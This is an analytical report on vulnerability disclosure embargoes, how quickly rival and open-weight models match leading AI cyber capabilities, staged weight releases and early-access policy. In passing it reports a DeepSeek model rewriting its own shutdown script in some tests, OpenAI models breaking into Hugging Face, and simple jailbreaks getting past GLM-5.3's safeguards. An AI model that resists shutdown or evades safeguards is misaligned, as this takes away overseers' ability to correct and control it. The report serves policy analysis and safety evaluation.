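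Something similar happened in April 2026, when Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for nine years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Lee's work inspired Hyunwoo Kim to look for similar vulnerabilities. Kim found Dirty Frag the same month. Copy Fail's nine years in the kernel gave little indication of how soon researchers would find a similar flaw once they knew what to look for.

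Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* attributes the end of that embargo to "parallel bug discovery." This stretches the term, because SiCk started from someone else's patch and so didn't find the flaw independently. Dirty Frag also isn't good evidence that AI causes duplicate discoveries, because SiCk says AI played no part.

### Has AI raised the rate?

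Maintainers who receive vulnerability reports mostly think that separate parties are finding the same flaws. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote in late April that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw within a single embargo. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, the kernel maintainer Kroah-Hartman (posting as greg k-h) described seeing duplicates from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, pointed to similar floods of reports at three DNS server projects.

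The widely used download tool curl stopped paying for security reports early in 2026, hoping to discourage worthless AI-written ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, later wrote that the worthless reports had largely disappeared. He said that nearly all reports now used AI to some degree, that most were very good, and that curl easily got very detailed duplicates.

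Counts are much scarcer. The most useful is in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), where Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimates that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. That is more than double the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, and well above the rate for Android. The invalid reports each seemed to be wrong in a different way.

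ROI AI, a company that finds bugs with AI, thinks people are exaggerating how often separate parties find the same flaw (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). It had reported about a dozen flaws to the cloud software project OpenStack, which had not called any of them invalid or duplicate. If a third of flaws had a second reporter, the chance of 12 in a row without one would be less than 1%. At the old rate of 12.7%, the chance would be about 20%, so ROI AI's experience fits that rate fairly well. But ROI AI sells bug-finding work, and OpenStack may not have finished checking its reports.

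AI has probably raised the rate, but nobody has shown by how much. Bagnall gave a rough impression, and there is no earlier figure for Samba to compare it with. The number of people searching has probably grown as well, which would produce more duplicates even if their tools had nothing in common. If each searcher has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw during an embargo, the chance that at least one finds it is about 10% with 100 searchers and 33% with 400.

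On 17 May 2026, Linus Torvalds complained that AI reports had made the kernel's security list almost unmanageable, with "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (*Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*). Many of these duplicates described bugs that developers had fixed a week or a month before. Such late reports waste maintainers' time, but they don't threaten an embargo that has already ended, so the number of duplicates overstates the risk to bugs that are still secret.

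The kernel project changed its rules in response. Torvalds called bugs found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret", and the project now asks people in its documentation to report them openly, according to Linux Compatible's *Linux Kernel 7.1 rc4 Brings Driver Fixes and a Blunt Warning*. Reporters can then see whether someone else has already reported the same bug, and maintainers no longer have to keep forwarding the same message privately.

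Open reporting also has drawbacks. ROI AI was unhappy when OpenStack publicly disclosed a serious bug that the company had reported. Bagnall also points out that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time. That is hard to arrange when a flaw has been public since the first report. Bagnall suspects that the right process depends on how people install the software. A workstation may update curl without anyone noticing, while OpenStack upgrades seem to take some engineers a lot of planning.

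Torvalds' rule makes most sense for flaws that a publicly available model can find, because an attacker can run the same search right away. It makes less sense for flaws that only an unreleased model can find. For example, while only Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview, nobody else could duplicate a search that required it.

### From flaws to models

AI developers have even more in common than people searching for bugs. They train similar kinds of model on similar chips, with much of the same text and code, and they read each other's research. When one company shows that a model can write working exploits, its rivals learn that it can be done. No study has counted how often developers separately reach the same capability, as Herr and colleagues did for software flaws, but what developers share and learn from each other gives good reason to expect their models to have similar capabilities.

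A particular software flaw may go years without a second finder. A quarter of the exploits in Ablon and Bogart's analysis were expected to last more than nine and a half years. A valuable capability is very unlikely to stay with one developer for that long. OpenAI reported a model competitive with Mythos Preview on one exploit test after only 80 days. Parallel discovery is therefore normal for models, and a developer planning a testing window needs to estimate the delay before another developer catches up.

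That delay also affects the flaws partners find with an early model, since others are much more likely to find the same flaws once they have a comparable model. Suppose partners hold 100 unpatched flaws, and a rival releases an equally capable model after 30 days. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, others would be expected to find about 0.5 of those flaws in the first month. If the rival's users then find a third of the remaining flaws in the next month, that adds about 33. These numbers are illustrative, but an average rate over the whole period would be misleading because it would hide the increase after the rival's release.

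Partners can prepare for that jump by first fixing the flaws that are easiest to find. Herr and colleagues recommend that, between two equally severe bugs, companies first patch the one in software with more rediscoveries, and ROI AI also treats duplicates as a useful guide to priorities. Partners with an early model can set priorities without waiting for duplicates by running the best publicly available model on the same code. They can start with the flaws both models find, because attackers can already find those.

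## How soon do rivals match the leading model, and can open weights be held back for testing?

In 2026, OpenAI took between a few weeks and three months to match the hacking skill of Anthropic's leading model, depending on the test. Open-weight models took roughly four to seven months to match the best closed ones. These gaps limit how long early access can stay exclusive. OpenAI faced the same problem in 2019 with a much weaker model that could not hack.

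### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published a much smaller version and kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) makes clear that the company knew others could reproduce the model. The company hoped that fewer organisations would do so at first, and that people would have time to discuss the consequences.

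OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in steps. In May it released the next size up, partly because many others could already train a similar model, and shared the full model with selected partners. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a full-sized copy. Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had also adopted staged releases for their own models.

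Later that month, two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience with language models published a full-sized copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google supplied. They adapted the Washington team's code, rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and got scores similar to the original's on most tests. They argued that a great many people could do the same, and that such models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

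OpenAI released its full model in November, even though others had published larger models since August. It wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI still learned something in those nine months. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Another partner showed that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. These results were useful regardless of who else had a copy. But the restriction on access failed about six months after the announcement, when one group decided to publish, although several others had held back.

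### Two closed models in the same month

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. UK AISI tested both on "The Last Ones", its 32-step simulated network attack, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the whole simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later also finished in 3 of 10 attempts. But by then UK AISI had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the institute's other simulated attack.

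Ten attempts are too few to show that a model scoring 6 is better than one scoring 3. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence that Anthropic was still ahead.

UK AISI's shorter tasks can't settle how Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 compare, because both models solved nearly all of them. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth too once testers removed a cap on how much text it could process.

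OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench 80 days after Anthropic announced it. By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute gives an open-weight model a set of hacking tasks, finds a closed model that does about as well, and counts the months between their releases.

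UK AISI has 96 short tasks, but its main set includes only the 70 that it could compare with older results. Eighteen of the 70 need only a general technical background, while eight usually take an expert with ten or more years of experience. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each task and ten attempts at The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Lag | Closest closed model on The Last Ones | Lag |
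|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

UK AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months in the institute's internal tests, so defenders have lost two or three months of preparation time. V4-Pro, the other model, may be further behind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, places it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the short tasks, which would put its lag on those tasks at five to eight months.

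The short tasks are stronger evidence than the simulated networks, because UK AISI has only a few networks and, when a model stalls in one, testers can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. The institute also didn't try hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. More importantly, GLM-5.2 matched models from February and earlier, so its results don't show how long open-weight models would need to match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

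In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower can, and one seven months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. That isn't an enormous advantage, particularly when the follower is much cheaper. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could afford about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

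### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August and caught up much further on some skills than on others. Z.ai reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software, slightly ahead of Fable 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6% (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Fable 5 had first gone on sale 66 days before GLM-5.3 was released.

GLM-5.3 is worse than the leading US models at turning a flaw into a working attack. Z.ai reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench. The leading US models averaged 76.2% in July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Z.ai and the institutes both report 24.4% for the older GLM-5.2, which suggests that their scores are comparable, unless Z.ai copied the institutes' figure.

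Outside estimates differ on how far GLM-5.3 trails the frontier overall. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares it with closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability. Anthropic's researchers argue that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", about five months after its announcement (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). If "similar" means equally good, the two estimates can't both be right, because a model that trails by six or seven months in August matches the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

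Barry's figure is probably the better guide to overall skill, because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and mainly claims that GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits without help. Irregular's tests also show a remaining gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which is the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

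For an attacker, though, the gap may be smaller than these tests imply. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, but ordinary customers can't switch them off. GPT-6 Astra, for example, will write exploits for vetted defenders but refuses nearly all the same requests from the public. A weaker model that refuses nothing could easily be more useful to an attacker.

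The lag also varies outside cybersecurity. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, but judged it only four months behind in cyber. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. These findings don't establish a lag for biology, and UK AISI warns against inferring one from its cyber results.

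### Will the lag grow?

The next Chinese models may take longer. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is running late, according to a Reuters report cited by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Z.ai had planned to release it in November and now aims for the end of the year, but the release could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027 if the company loses all access to computing power abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) collects these reports, which all come from insiders.

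Two main factors could widen Chinese models' lag behind the leading model. A new US rule requires an export licence for American chips going to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. Since September, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been making it harder to train other models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. They reportedly give suspicious customers worse answers or send their requests to weaker models. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months if distillation became impossible.

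If that happened, defenders would gain three to six months, far more than a longer testing window would probably give them. But there are reasons to doubt that it would happen. Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in 59 days without training a new base model. "Scaling post-training is all we did", the company wrote (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Post-training is the further training a model gets after its long initial run on text and code, and here it more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score.

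Blocking distillation, which is training a model on a rival model's answers, does little to stop a developer from teaching its model to hack through practice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments. By contrast, The Decoder suggests that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was weak at exploits because it had learned from Claude's answers, and Claude refuses advanced attack requests. The US government has accused Moonshot of such distillation.

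### How much of the lag does a window use up?

Executive Order 14409 allows the US government up to 30 days with a new model. If the government takes all 30, the partners wait that long before they start. That wait takes up 25% of the lag if an open-weight rival arrives after four months, or 14% if it arrives after seven.

These percentages treat the rival's arrival as a known date. In practice nobody knows it, so a developer might prefer to ask how likely it is that someone catches up during the window. Suppose three rivals each take 150 days on average, and that each is equally likely to get there on any given day. The chance that one of them hasn't matched the model after T days is exp(−T/150). If the three are independent, then

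P(at least one rival matches within T days) = 1 − exp(−3T/150)

For 30 days this is 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%.

| Window | One rival | Three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5% | 13% |
| 14 days | 9% | 24% |
| 30 days | 18% | 45% |
| 63 days | 34% | 72% |
| 90 days | 45% | 83% |

The first rival matches the leading model after 50 days on average, even though each rival takes an average of 150 days. A developer with several competitors will therefore overestimate its lead if it relies on its closest competitor's typical delay.

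The constant rate is a strong assumption, because it makes a rival that is still behind as likely to catch up on the first day as on the 150th. If each rival's catch-up time instead follows a bell curve with a mean of 150 days and a standard deviation of 60, the chance that at least one of three catches up within 30 days falls from 45% to about 7%.

The better assumption depends on the rival. OpenAI didn't wait for Mythos Preview before it began training GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's release could have fallen almost anywhere relative to Anthropic's. The constant rate is a reasonable rough model for developers like that. The open-weight results from 2026 mostly cluster between four and seven months, which looks more like a bell curve. The main threat to a 30-day window is therefore another leading closed developer, since open-weight models tend to arrive later.

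The formula's assumption that rivals catch up independently is also doubtful, because one new technique could bring several to parity in the same month. That makes it less likely than the formula implies that at least one rival will catch up early, but it means several may catch up together. Rivals may also match the model without releasing it to the public. Several groups replicated GPT-2 and kept their copies private, and Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners.

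Lags between release dates also leave out the time that each developer spends with a finished model before release. The lag in capability is

capability lag = release lag + leader's holding time − rival's holding time

If a rival releases its model 120 days after the leader, but the leader held its model for 60 days before release and the rival held its own for 14, the rival was actually 166 days behind. These holding times can be substantial. METR was observing a snapshot of Mythos 5.2 at least 47 days before its release.

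For defenders, the important date is when they first got the model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 143 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but many Glasswing partners had started using the model several weeks before the announcement.

### Kimi K3: eleven days online before the weights

An open-weight developer can offer its model online first and publish the weights later, which leaves time for testing. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

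| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It went online roughly 100 days after UK AISI published the April tests in which Mythos Preview first completed the exercise. The lag is longer when measured by average steps, because K3's average of 17 is about the same as that of Opus 4.6, which is 161 days older.

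K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, so anyone with an account could already ask it for this kind of help during the eleven days when its weights were held back.

The assessment was also limited by how Moonshot hosted K3. The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests and based their estimate of its overall skill on ExploitBench alone. A tester with the weights can do more. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests that Irregular ran on its own copy. K3 became the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, a few months after the first closed models did. It solved none of the firm's hardest tasks, which involve research on real targets.

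Open weights make it easier for outsiders to measure a model, but the best measurements may come after release, when the developer can no longer act on them. An open-weight developer could avoid this by first giving testers a private copy of the weights, at the risk of an early leak. A leak would matter less than for a closed model, since the developer plans to publish the weights anyway.

### GLM-5.3: two weeks for partners

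Z.ai went further than Moonshot. It presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model's hacking skills had developed faster than expected. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and said it would spend two weeks testing and strengthening the safeguards. It published the weights on 28 August.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

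The licence for the main model, GLM-5.3, does little to limit misuse. It lets people use, modify and sell the model. Only companies that rent out models and have annual revenue above $10 billion must first pass a security review by Z.ai. The review requirement affects the largest cloud providers, and a criminal would ignore it. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the MIT licence, which doesn't require a review.

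Hardware is a more practical barrier. The full model takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, and even the most heavily compressed version needs 217. Cornelißen argues that an attacker who can afford a machine that large could have bought access to a commercial model for $20, so the release lowers the barrier less than the headlines suggest. But this gives too little weight to the advantage of a model whose provider can't refuse a request or close an account, as Cornelißen partly concedes. A computer that costs about €10,000 can run a moderately compressed version, and an organised criminal group could easily afford one.

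Cornelißen wrote on 29 August that outsiders couldn't tell whether the two weeks had helped. A month later, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and nobody has published a similar test of the 14 August version of GLM-5.3. Even if the two weeks helped, the published model was evidently still easy to misuse.

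The partners' two weeks also look short for the amount of work. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, whose maintainers were already struggling with AI-written reports. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This is probably more useful than the delay, because the scans can continue after the weights are released.

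### What can a delay still achieve?

Suppose a developer already offers a model online and is deciding whether to delay publishing the weights. Its filters, monitoring and account bans won't apply to downloaded copies. The copies will keep the model's trained refusals, but anyone with the weights can usually remove them. CAISI similarly says that people running GLM-5.2 on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

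The chance to fix flaws is therefore the weakest reason to delay an open-weight release. In two weeks, a developer could improve its filters, but these protect only people who use the model online. It could also do more refusal training, which may deter casual users who download the model and leave it unchanged but won't stop a capable attacker.

The head start gained by delaying the release of a model's weights depends on who can use the model in the meantime. If only vetted partners can, they get a short but real advantage. If the model is already online with weak safeguards, attackers can start at the same time, and the delay only denies them private, unmonitored use. That may still be valuable if the developer watches accounts closely, because attackers who know this may prefer to wait for the weights.

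Delaying the release of open weights helps measurement most, because the developer can still publish later but can't take back weights once they are public. During the delay, the developer can learn how people misuse the online version, and outside testers can see what the model does with the filters off. The delay helps only if the results could change whether or when the developer publishes, which they can't if it has already promised a date and will publish whatever the tests find.

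Holding weights back for longer also delays their benefits. UK AISI notes that open-weight models let people keep their data private and do safety research that needs access to a model's internals. Defenders sometimes need them too. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards on US models blocked requests for help with the investigation, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2.

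### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek set out a policy that could stop it from publishing a model. The policy requires separate approvals for online service and for open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must test the model with its external filters removed for four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

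About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. Testing only the online service would have badly understated the risk of the weights.

The policy then sorts the model into one of three tiers for each risk.

| Tier | How the model compares with others | Condition for publishing the weights |
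|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, mitigations and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, and the analysis must show a sufficient safety margin |

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, product and other teams, and outside experts join when necessary, according to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. DeepSeek also promises to keep its evaluators separate from the teams that manage releases. But it doesn't commit to publishing its full safety analysis, so outsiders would have to rely on the committee's own account of the margin. The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December,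 according to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), so it's unclear whether the policy still stands.

GLM-5.3's cyber tier would have depended on the choice of test. When it came out, it scored slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which would have made it L3, but its ExploitBench score would have made it L2. An attacker needs the skills measured by both tests, so a cautious developer would use the higher tier.

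The larger problem is that the tiers depend on what other developers have released. The limit for L1 rises each time a developer publishes a more dangerous model. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3, DeepSeek could publish a model with nearly the same hacking skills under its standard procedures, even though nobody had shown that GLM-5.3 was safe to release. Setting L1 by comparison still makes some sense, since a model weaker than one anyone can already download adds little danger.

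## Who is left out of early access, and what do they do about it?

Organisations left out of early access wait longer for protection and have no duty to keep the secret. A coordinator who adds an organisation protects that organisation's users sooner but creates another possible source of a leak.

The leak formula gives a rough idea of when adding a member is worthwhile. Suppose ten Linux distributions know about an embargoed flaw, each with a 0.05% chance of leaking it each day, and an eleventh asks to join. If it stays out, its users wait five days after publication for a patch. Letting it join makes a leak slightly more likely, and a leak would expose every distribution's users until the agreed date.

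| Length of embargo | Average extra exposure for every user if the eleventh joins | Share of all users the eleventh must serve to be worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 1 hour | 1% |
| 63 days | About 19 hours | 16% |

The last column compares that extra exposure with the 120 hours that the eleventh member's own users would otherwise wait. The shorter the embargo, therefore, the more members it can have. These numbers are illustrative, and they give an hour of exposure the same weight before and after publication. Exposure is probably worse after publication, when every attacker can read about the flaw, which is a reason to admit more members.

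A tester who uses an AI model through an interface can't leak the model itself, so adding a second government tester should usually pose less risk to secrecy than adding another company to a software embargo.

### OpenBSD and the Wi-Fi flaw

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven, found a weakness in WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. His attack, KRACK, made a device reinstall an encryption key it had already used, which could let someone within radio range read its traffic.

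Vanhoef told OpenBSD about the flaw on 15 July and planned to publish around the end of August. OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, objected that it was very discouraging for an open-source developer to write a fix and then hold it back for a month. As a compromise, Vanhoef allowed OpenBSD to release a patch without explaining what it was for. CERT/CC later joined the coordination, and the publication date moved to 16 October. OpenBSD released its patch on 30 August, 47 days before that date.

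Vanhoef later regretted the compromise, because someone could have rediscovered the attack by reading the patch. He wrote on his KRACK website that OpenBSD will now be notified of flaws closer to the end of an embargo. Stefan Sperling, the OpenBSD developer who handled the report, replied that the project had kept to the original date with Vanhoef's consent, and that others had moved the date.

OpenBSD didn't break its word, but its patch put users of other systems at some risk. Nobody is known to have worked out KRACK from it. Vanhoef's response of warning OpenBSD later seems sensible, because it still gives the project some time to prepare and leaves less time for an early patch to do harm. Excluding the project completely would have left its users unprotected on publication day and its developers free to publish anything they found on their own.

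### What members of linux-distros owe

The private linux-distros list has public rules on who can join. Openwall's criteria require a distribution to have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's record of fixing security problems, releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. A distribution that only repackages another one must show that early warning would help it ship fixes sooner. The person applying also needs someone to vouch for them, either a current list member or a long-standing participant in the public security list who has no tie to the applicant.

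Members also have to contribute work to the list and promptly report to it if they share information more widely than the rules allow. They may use secret information to fix the problem for their distribution's users, but they may protect their own servers early only in rare, extreme cases, and then only with changes that reveal as little as possible.

This last rule limits the commercial value of membership. Amazon, for example, can prepare a patch for everyone who uses its Linux system, but it can't normally use the list to secure its own data centres weeks before its competitors. The companies that heard about Heartbleed privately were not bound by such a rule, and several of them patched their own services first.

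The flaws are secret but the criteria are public, so an applicant can see why it failed and what to change. An attacker who reads the criteria learns nothing about any particular flaw.

### China's reporting rule

Governments can also demand early access. A Chinese regulation that took effect on 1 September 2021 requires companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. It also bars people from giving unpublished details of these flaws to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker.

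Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, tested the rule within three months. Many Java programs use Log4j, a free component, to record events, and an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a short piece of text. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021, and details became public on 9 December. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing security information because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

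Alibaba had followed coordinated disclosure by telling the people who could write the fix. The ministry also had a reason to want an early report, since Chinese companies and agencies ran Log4j too. But a government that hears of a flaw before a patch exists can use it to attack. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, raised this concern in its 2022 report on Log4j. Microsoft suggested the same year that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese state groups' growing use of unknown flaws. That is plausible, but a rise over one year could have other causes.

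Executive Order 14409 also gives a government first access. It differs from the other scheme in that it is voluntary on paper and covers models instead of individual flaws. But a foreign government has much the same reason to worry about both, because the state that sees a dangerous model or flaw first may use it for attack as well as defence.

### Who picks the trusted partners?

Under the US order, the developer and the government choose trusted partners together, but the order doesn't say what makes an organisation eligible. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources said in July that the administration had taken over the choice through a programme called Gold Eagle, and that Anthropic's Glasswing list and OpenAI's Daybreak list both needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary. CNBC had only two sources,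 but OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks earlier makes their account fairly believable.

Four months after the order, there were no public eligibility criteria for early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that without such criteria, nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. It proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs. It also objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations while the agencies keep the final decision.

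The case for publishing criteria is stronger than the case for adding an assessor. The federation concedes that another assessor would take time and money, and the government has at most 30 days with a model. Publishing criteria would use none of those days. The linux-distros list has used public criteria for years, although its members handle details that an attacker could use immediately.

Officials have a reason to keep some partners' names secret. A list of the power companies and banks with access to a powerful hacking model would show criminals whose accounts to steal. But publishing the criteria for choosing partners doesn't require naming anyone.

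Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that early-access status can give a company an advantage in government procurement and keep competitors out. A bank might want early access mainly to fix its own systems, which would still benefit the public. A software company could also advertise its status to customers who can't find out why its competitor was left out.

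Organisations excluded from early access now have a clearer way to apply for some models, though applying doesn't guarantee a fair decision. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described access to Mythos 5 as limited to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government, with a broader programme to follow. By November, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, as Anthropic explained at the model's launch.

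### Smaller laboratories and the private framework

Small AI developers have a different complaint. They want to know the rules for their own models and to have a say in writing them. They mostly aren't asking to use a rival's model early.

In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework in August. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. A small company therefore couldn't easily tell whether its next model would qualify.

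The exemption for open-weight models could help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles before release. But some open-weight developers see it as a disadvantage, because customers may prefer a closed model that seems to have government approval. Companies that publish weights told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

There isn't yet much evidence that any company has lost customers because of the exemption. The framework was days old when Nolan wrote, and the companies were describing fears, not lost sales. Their worry is still reasonable, because a government that tests only some models and keeps its reasons secret can easily create the impression that it has endorsed the ones it tests. Officials could reduce this effect by stating publicly what a review does and doesn't certify.

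Some employees of large developers may also be left out. Nolan, citing Axios, writes that companies have to keep submitted models in high-security environments during the government's review, with detailed logs and limits on which employees can use them. These restrictions address a real danger, since OpenAI's unreleased models did harm while still inside the company. But they may also slow repairs to the safeguards, because the engineers making those repairs need to run the model.

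The critics disagree about what should replace the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and thought it might be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had objected to the limits on Sol, is co-sponsoring a bill to move oversight to a civilian agency. Publishing the rules would partly address both complaints, although Thierer wants less government control and Trahan wants that control to be more open.

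### Britain loses and regains early access

The longest public dispute over exclusion was about UK AISI, which has always needed the developers' consent to access American models. In the first week of September 2026, two developers treated it very differently. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it early access.

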